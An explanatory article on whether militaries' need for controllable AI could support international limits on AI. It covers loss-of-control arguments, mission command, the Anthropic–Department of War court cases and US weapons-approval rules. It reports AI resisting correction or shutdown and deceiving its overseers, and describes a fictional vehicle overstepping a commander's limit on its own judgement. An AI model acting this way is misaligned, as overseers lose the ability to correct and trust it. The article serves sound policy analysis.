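# Armed forces' need for controllable AI as a ground for international restraint

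## What is the argument that armed forces have reason to restrain AI?

Armed forces depend on command authority, the legal power of a commander to direct forces and to answer for what they do. A weapon or planning system that ignores its operators is useless to a commander and may endanger its owner more than the enemy. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect that some advanced AI systems will escape the control of the people responsible for them. They infer that generals and defence ministries share an interest with AI safety researchers in stopping anyone from building such systems. Rival powers tend to distrust one another's appeals to ethics, so an interest that each holds for its own reasons might be a stronger basis for an international agreement.

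Set out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. Armed forces need controllable systems: systems that do what their authorised users direct, stay within set bounds, and remain open to correction or shutdown by those users.
2. Some advanced AI systems would not be controllable in this sense.
3. Armed forces therefore have an interest in nobody building such systems, whether they themselves or their rivals.
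4. That shared interest can ground a binding agreement between states.

Hardly anyone disputes that armed forces need obedient systems, but whether some AI systems would escape control is a contested technical forecast. Premise 3 is a larger inference than it seems. An army can refuse to field an unreliable weapon and still be pleased that a rival has fielded one, since a weapon that fails in enemy hands is an advantage. The two sides share an interest in restraint only where one side's failure also hurts the other. That interest also has to compete with an older one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) observed in a paper on military AI that armed forces want to stay ahead of their competitors, or at least not fall behind, so they generally pursue any technology that might help them fight.

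### Three versions

Writers have drawn conclusions of very different strength from armed forces' need for controllable AI. Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania (2019) drew the most modest one in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They worried that military powers would rush to deploy systems that were "unsafe, untested, or unreliable" to gain an edge, and that several such systems could interact and set off an escalation nobody had chosen. In a January 2020 article for *Defense One*, they gave an example in which a failure of Russian control would also be a problem for another state: Poseidon, a nuclear-armed Russian underwater drone that can navigate by itself, loses its way and enters that state's waters.

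Imbrie and Kania proposed that rivals cooperate on safety. They would first agree on definitions. Outside experts, with or without officials, would then discuss testing methods and problems such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the intended task. If that went well, the armed forces might talk to each other directly. As a precedent, Imbrie and Kania cited the Cold War, when the United States developed permissive action links, code locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and offered to share them. These locks make an arsenal safer without reducing it, and most of the proposals for AI would likewise make military systems safer without reducing their number.

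Imbrie and Kania also saw that help with safety may make a competitor's machine learning more reliable and so let the competitor field military systems sooner. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) partly answers this concern by separating technical cooperation from nontechnical cooperation, such as talks about risk management frameworks, the capability levels that should cause alarm, or how to run a safety institute, which are less likely to speed up Chinese development. The modest version of the argument needs only a weak form of premise 2, because ordinary brittleness is enough to motivate it, and it does not extend to premise 4. The whole argument depends on how much different countries care about reliability when they field weapons, which Imbrie and Kania left for further study.

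A middle version of the argument is that rivals can agree to keep humans in charge of certain decisions. It has no single author, and its best-known expression is diplomatic. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported the statement and added that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding about major military operations, according to the US Treasury Secretary in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*. This version rests almost entirely on premise 1. A government might want a human to decide on nuclear use even if its AI obeyed perfectly, because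 a human can answer for the decision.

Max Tegmark, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, makes the strong version of the argument. In his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, he attacked the "entente" strategy of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI by scaling up quickly and blocking adversaries' access to advanced chips. Tegmark replied that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans, is a suicide race. Unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, he argues that this race would end in massive losses for both sides if either builds AGI,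 because researchers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it.

Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which people can control and which helps them reach specific goals. Each state would set national safety standards for AI, as states already do for drugs and aircraft, out of self-interest and without waiting for a treaty. Developers would have to offer quantitative guarantees like those for jet engines, whose permitted failure rate he puts at below 0.0001 per cent per hour. AGI would fail such a test until someone knew how to control it, so each state would hold it back at home. Once the United States and China had both done so, they would have reason to harmonise their standards and press the rest of the world to follow. *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024), a reply that November to a congressional commission's proposal for a crash programme to build AGI,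 makes the same case in terms of national security and lists defence among the fields that tool AI would strengthen.

*The Hopium Wars* discusses the armed forces in one sentence, in which Tegmark writes that today's military AI is tool AI because military leaders do not want to lose control of their technology. He cites no doctrine, procurement rule or test record, so the claim is a plausible assumption that still needs checking. The argument also depends on whether a government believes it can keep control of its own AI. By Tegmark's account, Amodei and others who favour the entente accept that smarter-than-human AI could take over, but predict that they will not lose control of theirs. A government that shares their confidence will expect to fall behind if it holds back. One that shares Tegmark's pessimism has reason to abstain whatever its rival does, but abstaining would not protect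 it from a rival that carries on.

The self-interest Tegmark appeals to can also lead to much milder restraint without a treaty. Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which the United States and China would each adopt safeguards against the risks of AI for the sake of their own security, regardless of what the other does, while both keep advancing the technology. According to the proposal, binding and enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now.

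### Why some systems might not obey

What separates Tegmark's conclusion from Carnegie's is mostly premise 2. Its fullest defence is Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025). Aguirre is Tegmark's colleague at the Future of Life Institute, so the strong version and its main technical support come from the same organisation. His subject is superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. (The Trump administration's "super intelligence", or SI, is a different thing: a name that US officials have used since 2026 for AI in general.)

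Aguirre begins by defining meaningful human control through five properties:

- comprehensibility: people can understand what the system is doing and why;
- goal modification: they can change what it is trying to achieve;
- behavioural boundaries: they can fix limits that it will not cross;
- decision override: they can reverse a particular choice;
- emergency shutdown: they can turn it off.

A commander expects most of the things on this list from a subordinate unit. Aguirre then gives three arguments that people could not keep this kind of control over a superintelligence.

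He argues first that control is adversarial because it sets people against an entity that is faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. He expects people to lose that contest whatever constraints they begin with. The contest would arise from instrumental convergence, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises as the tendency of a sufficiently goal-directed agent to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, since these help with almost any objective. The same review rates a system that resists correction as much harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. This matters for the military argument because armed forces have long experience of weapons that malfunction, but those weapons do not work against the people trying to repair them.

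Aguirre's next argument holds even if the system's goals match its owners'. He imagines a company that runs at 50 times the speed of its human chief executive. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in his newsletter, *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025), that well-meaning staff find ways to work around an executive who is hardly ever available, so the executive loses authority without any mutiny. The point applies readily to a headquarters whose staff officers work at machine speed.

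His remaining argument is that the conditions in which companies build AI work against careful control measures, even where such measures exist. These conditions include competitive races, economic pressure to delegate, and the chance that systems will spread on their own.

These arguments have different consequences for policy. Governments could directly weaken the pressures of competition by agreeing to slow the race, but the gaps in speed and capability would remain even without a race. Aguirre allows that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers used formally verified systems (systems with mathematically proven properties) and expanded them gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. His claim is therefore about superintelligence as companies are now trying to build it. That is enough to support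 premise 2, which covers only some systems, but the claim applies much less to the narrower software that armed forces buy today. Part of his evidence is that present systems already show deception and resistance to shutdown. Clark finds the case harder to rebut for that reason, but the step from these systems to a superintelligence remains an extrapolation. Aguirre recommends no policy in the paper.

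He also stresses that control differs from alignment, which is whether an AI system's aims match what people want. In an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*, he described a spectrum from obedient systems, which are loyal to their user, to sovereign ones, which act on their own goals in the broad interest of humanity. Some people who worry about AI might accept a sufficiently benevolent sovereign system, but a commander could not, because nobody can hold command authority over a system that takes no orders. Armed forces therefore share safety advocates' interest in control more than their interest in alignment.

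### Training, deployment and computing power

Restraint could act on how developers make a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* outlines the process. The model is a neural network, a mathematical structure made up of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. To train it, developers choose a score that measures how well the network performs a task, such as predicting the next fragment of a text. An algorithm checks how small changes to the weights would affect the score, adjusts the weights to improve it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then refine the model by rewarding the behaviour they want.

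The worry about control starts with the fact that nobody writes a trained model's behaviour down as instructions. A chess program may play moves that no human could foresee, but it will only play chess. A general-purpose model may surprise its makers even in the range of things it can do. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, learned to generate text and picked up many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

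After training, the developer or a customer such as a defence ministry deploys the model by connecting it to users, data and other software. The model may only answer questions, or it may work as an agent that takes actions itself. The same weights can run a chatbot, a logistics planner and a targeting tool, so a rule about use has to cover each application, whereas a rule about training applies before any of them exist.

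The distinction between the two stages matters for premise 3. If all the danger arose after deployment, an army could protect itself by not deploying the system. A case for limits on training therefore has to show either that a system can do harm before anyone deploys it, or that its owners will deploy it once they have it. Tegmark argues the first when he compares AGI with bioengineering work that could cause a pandemic, where safety standards cover development as well as sale. Aguirre's account of competitive pressure supports the second.

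Proposals to limit training usually take hold of computing power, or compute, because it is the ingredient that outsiders can most easily count. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed to train a standard model at about six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments (tokens) in the training data. For 500 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

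If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips finish the job in about nine days, while 1,000 chips need well over two years. Training at the frontier within a reasonable time therefore requires buying a very large number of chips and supplying the power to run them. Clark reports that Facebook has described training clusters of more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of this work. The largest training run that he could attribute to the US government used a few thousand. A limit on training would therefore affect private companies well before it affected military laboratories.

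A compute threshold is a line on this scale above which special duties or prohibitions apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This presumption triggers duties for the developer but forbids nothing, though an international cap could use the same measure. Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability because the relation between them shifts. Clark describes research from Stanford University and the company Together AI in which models small enough for a personal computer answered 88.7 per cent of simple one-step queries accurately, against about 23 per cent in 2023. The finding concerns running models and does not cover harder work, but it suggests that any fixed threshold would need regular revision. Developers can also add abilities after training by giving a model memory and tools, which a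 count of training operations does not capture.

### Four levels of restraint

"Restraint" can mean anything from a test an army sets for its own drones to a worldwide cap on AI training. These measures differ in what they restrict and who can undo them.

| Level | What it is | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safeguard | A rule, test or design feature that a state applies to its own systems | That state, by itself | Trials that a drone must pass before a unit receives it |
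| Confidence-building measure | A voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their forces | Either side can drop it | A hotline for AI incidents |
| Use limit | An agreed restriction on the tasks or decisions that states may give to AI, whatever the model | The parties together | Human control over nuclear launch |
| Training limit | An agreed restriction on which AI systems anyone may train | The parties together | A cap on computing power, or a safety condition that developers must meet first |

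Imbrie and Kania propose internal safeguards and confidence-building measures. Biden and Xi's statement sets out a use limit but lacks the force of a treaty. Tegmark's plan is harder to classify because a national ban on uncontrollable AGI would restrict training, but the state that adopted it could repeal it alone. The ban would therefore begin as an internal safeguard and become a training limit only when states bind one another to it. The argument relies on premise 4 for that last step, and critics doubt that the premise supports it, mainly because of concerns about verification and enforcement.

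Other groups argue for restraining AI development without relying on a military premise. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed the mechanisms a US-China agreement might need, including chip tracking, training thresholds and inspections.

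Support for one level of restraint does not imply support for the next. An officer who wants systems the force can use may for that reason both insist on demanding tests and oppose a cap on training. A hotline takes no capability away from either side, and a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch leaves both free to train whatever they like. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. As the summit closed, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

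## What do armed forces want when they ask for controllable AI?

Officers, engineers and lawyers use the word "control" for at least four properties:

- obedience: the system carries out the orders of people in the chain of command and of nobody else;
- reliability: it does its task correctly at a known rate, under stated conditions;
- predictability: its users can foresee how it will behave in conditions that nobody tested;
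- interruptibility: someone with authority can stop or redirect it in time to make a difference.

A weapon can have some of these properties and lack others. A simple contact mine works reliably and does the same thing every time, but the crew that laid it cannot call it off. A remotely piloted drone with a poor engine is unreliable, but its pilot can steer it and call it back while the engine is running.

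The gap between reliability and predictability causes much of the trouble with AI. If a test team runs 3,000 trials without a failure, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent, but only in conditions like those of the trials. Three thousand runs in a desert are weak evidence of how a system will perform in snow, and an enemy will look for conditions that the testers left out. Engineers can often work out from a conventional machine's design how it will behave in new conditions, but they have much less to reason from with a trained neural network.

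*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at two Australian universities and RAND Australia, describes a mild hypothetical case. A self-driving supply vehicle joins an infantry platoon and keeps following the sergeant, and the soldiers start to treat it like the platoon's dog. It follows the sergeant because a quirk in its reward function, the score that shaped its behaviour, makes it favour familiar data when it chooses which beacon to follow. The vehicle might pass every driving test, and the soldiers would still be wrong about what it would do if medics carried the sergeant to the rear.

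Obedience can also lead to bad results. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a convoy that turns out to be carrying refugees, and the system hits it as instructed. The system was obedient, reliable and predictable, and the harm came from the order. Many countries' military law requires soldiers to refuse plainly unlawful orders, so armed forces do not want unconditional obedience even from people.

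### Mission command

Military doctrine separates command from control. The Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use lists five elements of command, which are responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower. It is authority over part of what subordinate organisations do, and it mostly concerns carrying out orders.

Many Western armed forces profess mission command, a philosophy that goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army. The commander states an intent (the operation's purpose, broad method and desired result) and sets limits and an acceptable level of risk. Subordinates then work out how to carry it out. Australian doctrine treats initiative as a duty, so a lieutenant who waits for instructions while the situation changes is failing in that duty. NATO has made mission command its overarching command philosophy, though practice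 varies considerably between members.

Armies that work this way already tolerate much unpredictability. A colonel may not know which bridge a lieutenant will cross, but expects the lieutenant to pursue the same end and respect the same limits. Training, common culture and trust make that expectation reasonable.

Whether it can extend to machines is still disputed. For about a decade, diplomats and scholars have discussed autonomous weapons in terms of "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues take four recurring elements from the literature. Operators need training and clear information. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to use it. Designers and testers have to make the system predictable and highly reliable. A framework of accountability has to cover the system from first design to retirement.

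Hepworth and colleagues think this standard fits war badly. Close supervision depends on a steady data link, which the enemy will try to jam. It also slows the system down, and speed was one reason for buying it. They propose "meaningful human command" instead. A commander would give the machine an intent and a set of limits, and the machine would work out the rest, perhaps passing parts of the task to other machines. Designers would shape the constraints and preferences within which the machine chooses, rather than try to predict each action, which may be impossible. Humans would remain accountable through the unit's existing structure.

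Their worked example is fictional. A soldier lies unconscious and needs surgery, but enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander sends an uncrewed ground vehicle. Its software offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one, and a slow one that is well hidden. The commander picks the partly covered route, puts concealment ahead of speed, and orders the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust on the trail slows it down, adding 2 to 3 per cent, which is within its authority. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle requests guidance, detects that the message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it when the vehicle is already partway round.

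Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, and a good human driver would probably have done the same. Stopping in a radio dead zone with a dying passenger would have been dangerous. But the vehicle exceeded a limit just when nobody could correct it, based on its own estimate of what the commander wanted. A vehicle with a slightly wrong estimate would follow the same rule and do something the commander would have forbidden.

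The example is thin evidence that real machines could be trusted this far. Robert Bunker had earlier reached mixed conclusions on whether machines could meet four principles of mission command: shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues answer a qualified yes on all four, largely because of events in a story they wrote themselves. They accept that mutual trust cannot apply to a machine. They also acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side and have yet to define what it would mean for the machine.

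Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), whose study Hepworth and colleagues cite, found that US military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where humans directed robots than in one where the machine gave the directions. This is some evidence of what future officers would accept, but cadets have little experience of command, and their stated willingness to deploy may differ from what they would decide in the field. Their preference also concerns who gives the orders, so it does not show how much unreliability or unpredictability officers would tolerate in a machine that follows them.

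### Where commanders and safety advocates agree

Safety advocates mainly fear AI systems that resist correction, while most of commanders' worries about equipment are more ordinary. The two groups want different things in each sense of "control", though individuals in each group vary.

| Sense of control | What a commander tends to want | What a safety advocate tends to want |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Lawful orders carried out without argument | Acceptance of correction, often with refusal of seriously harmful requests |
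| Reliability | A failure rate low enough to plan around | Assurance about the worst failure, even if it is rare |
| Predictability | Known ends and limits, with freedom over the means | Aims that stay the same when the system gains ability or nobody is watching |
| Interruptibility | A way to stop the system, which jamming or speed may force the commander to give up | A way to stop the system that works even when stopping defeats its goal |

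The two groups' concerns overlap where a system acts against the direction of those with authority over it and they cannot correct or stop it in time. Neither group wants such a system on its own side. Of Aguirre's five properties of meaningful control, the abilities to change the system's goals, override its decisions and shut it down are the most directly relevant.

Many military and AI safety concerns lie outside the overlap. A missile that misses one time in twenty matters a great deal to an artillery officer but very little to someone worried about superintelligence. A very powerful system that reliably obeys a ruler bent on conquest could meet every military requirement in the table, but many people who work on AI safety would still consider it a disaster.

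Mission command could enlarge the overlap. A commander who supervises every step can tolerate a machine that understands the mission poorly, because a human will catch its mistakes. But a commander who states an intent and then loses the radio link has to rely on the machine having understood it. The armed forces then have a version of the alignment problem too, because they need the system's aims to match the commander's, even in situations the commander did not foresee.

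### Who is to hold the control?

The definition of a controllable system leaves open who counts as an authorised user and whether the company that built the system has a say. That question reached the courts in 2026 in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, since 2024. Anthropic's relationship with the Department was good at first, according to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

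To protect the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a weaker safeguard that records risk scores but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Department's usage policy was also looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the Department did with the model.

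In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, instructed the Department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

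Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's capabilities and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, if it did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He warned that the Department might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

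Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designations followed in early March, under two statutes.

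#### Two accounts of reliability

Anthropic's case rested partly on engineering reliability. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and denied that the company was second-guessing military operations. Anthropic also objected on moral grounds, believing that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose. It accepted that the Department makes military decisions, and offered several times to help it switch suppliers.

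The Department worried about whether the tool would be available when a commander needed it. In a four-page memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that the model might degrade as the company introduced new data. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later traced this claim to a meeting in December 2025 at which, by his account, the company's leaders said that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. If that is what they said, the Department's alarm is easy to understand, because an officer who has to call a company during a battle does not have full command authority.

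*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the brief that the America First Policy Institute filed in support of the government. The brief argued more generally that a supplier's power to withhold a critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it is an operational risk, even if the supplier does not want to sabotage anything. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported.

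Hegseth had asked for access for every lawful purpose, which implied a limit, so both sides accepted that there should be one. They disagreed about whether the law alone should set it or whether the developer could add further restrictions.

#### The California ruling

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. She heard full arguments on 30 July and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) covers the July hearing in a live diary.

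The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found little support for the technical fears in Michael's memorandum. Anthropic had given unrebutted evidence that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. Updating the model means training a replacement, which the Department and outside cloud providers test before it is approved for operations. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

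The government's one remaining technical worry was that Anthropic might quietly build its own moral and policy judgements into a model before delivery. AI safety researchers similarly fear that training can leave a model with dispositions that ordinary tests do not reveal. Lin observed that the government's record did not explain why the Department's own testing would miss hidden biases.

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it due process. The statute behind this designation also concerns sabotage by an "adversary", which Anthropic was not. The evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, which said of the contract they were still negotiating, "I think we are very close here." Lin stressed that the Department remained free to buy its AI elsewhere.

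#### The Washington ruling

The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a separate statute that allows agencies to exclude risky suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Department obtains vital AI during an active conflict.

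At the hearing in May, two of the three judges focused on predictability. Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But this concern applies to every large language model, as the government had conceded in California. The Department went on using other companies' models, which suggests that it accepts unpredictability from a supplier it expects to comply. Even its distrust of Anthropic had limits. The California order cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, part of the Department, had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

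On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and held that a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this statute required malice too. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not need to contradict the California court on this point, because the act covers tampering by "any person" while the other statute refers to an adversary. The two courts did disagree on free speech. The D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation.

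By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates. On this view, the developer's influence over training is a risk to command even if the developer has no access afterwards.

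#### When a model refuses

The majority also relied on past refusals. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The California court saw no sign that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution. Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit thought the same episode helped show that the Department reasonably feared people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

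The appeals court also cited evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms of use. The California court gives a milder account of what may be the same incident. In its account, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation while speaking to another contractor, and Amodei then told the Department that the company had no objection.

A developer can count a refusal as a success when the user counts it as a failure. If a company trains its model to turn down dangerous requests in biology, and the model turns one down, the safeguard has worked. But to a commander who has given a lawful order, a refusal looks like disobedience by a subordinate who cannot be disciplined and may or may not refuse again in an hour. It also matters a great deal whether a limit is set by contract or by training. In an emergency, an officer can break a usage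 policy and leave the lawyers to argue about it later, but has no quick way around a trained refusal. Anthropic's two disputed limits were contractual, while the D.C. Circuit was mostly concerned about trained refusals.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to bring generals and safety advocates together. Some safeguards that developers build in to protect the public will look like loss of control to a defence ministry, because someone outside the chain of command chose them. The Department responded in this case by looking for a more compliant supplier. Its demand did not address which models companies should not train.

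#### The latest state of the case

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, and other former national security officials supported the request (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

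Both rulings stand for now. The California court has permanently blocked the wider measures, so other government agencies may use Claude. The Department may still exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, and MeriTalk reports that defence contractors may use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon.

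## What must a military AI system pass before it is fielded?

In the Anthropic case, Judge Lin noted that the government had not explained why the Department's own tests would miss a bias hidden in Claude. Whether they would miss it depends on what the tests involve. The Department's most detailed rules are for weapons, and the easiest way to understand them is to follow one imagined weapon through the process.

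Suppose the US Army wants a small armed drone that can hunt tanks after jamming has cut its radio link. A soldier gives it a search area ten kilometres square and 40 minutes of flying time. Within those limits, a neural network examines the camera images for enemy tanks, and the drone picks one and dives into it without human approval.

The main rulebook is *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), which the Department of Defense issued to replace a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific group of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. The drone is therefore autonomous, even though a soldier chose the kind of target, the place and the time.

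All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be tested, but only some autonomous ones need approval from senior officials. The exemptions cover human-supervised weapons that defend a base or vehicle against objects such as incoming missiles, and weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The tank hunter is an offensive weapon, so it needs approval. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. A language model that drafts a target list for a staff officer probably falls outside it, though the model could influence the same strike.

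### Design and first approval

The drone's designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human to approve each attack, though officials sometimes describe it as stricter. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". Yet the tank hunter would have nobody in the loop once its link failed, and the directive provides a way to approve it. Targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

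People exercise much of their control over such a drone through limits they set in advance. If it cannot complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator. With the link jammed, it can only break off. Hepworth and colleagues' fictional ground vehicle instead exceeded its limit because it could not reach its commander. The drone also needs protection against tampering, a display that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

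The directive incorporates five ethical principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" comes closest to what safety advocates mean by control. Under this principle, the Department commits to building AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to keeping the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. That ability corresponds to interruptibility, and to emergency shutdown on Aguirre's list. But the principle does not specify how fast a shutdown must work or what happens if the enemy jams the command. The directive recognises a class of operator-supervised weapons, in which a human can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it does not require every autonomous weapon to belong to that class.

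In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary, Kathleen Hicks, set out six tenets for putting the principles into practice: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI ecosystem, and the AI workforce. Most of them are instructions to the organisation. Warfighter trust, for instance, calls for training and a test framework with real-time monitoring and user feedback. Requirements validation means writing responsible AI into what the armed forces ask suppliers to build. None of the tenets sets a threshold that the drone must meet before it is fielded.

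Before formal development can begin, the drone needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check whether the design limits the risk to people and objects that are not targets, whether adequate test plans exist, and whether lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Formal development starts fairly late. In a major programme it starts at a decision point called Milestone B, and in other programmes after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation phase. By then, engineers may have trained several versions of the network. The Army needs the first approval to turn the technology into a weapon, but no one needs it to train the AI.

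### Testing the network and the drone

Verification means checking whether a drone meets its specification, such as recognising a tank from two kilometres away, and validation means checking whether that specification fits the task. A drone could pass verification and fail validation if the enemy puts out inflatable tanks that look real from that distance.

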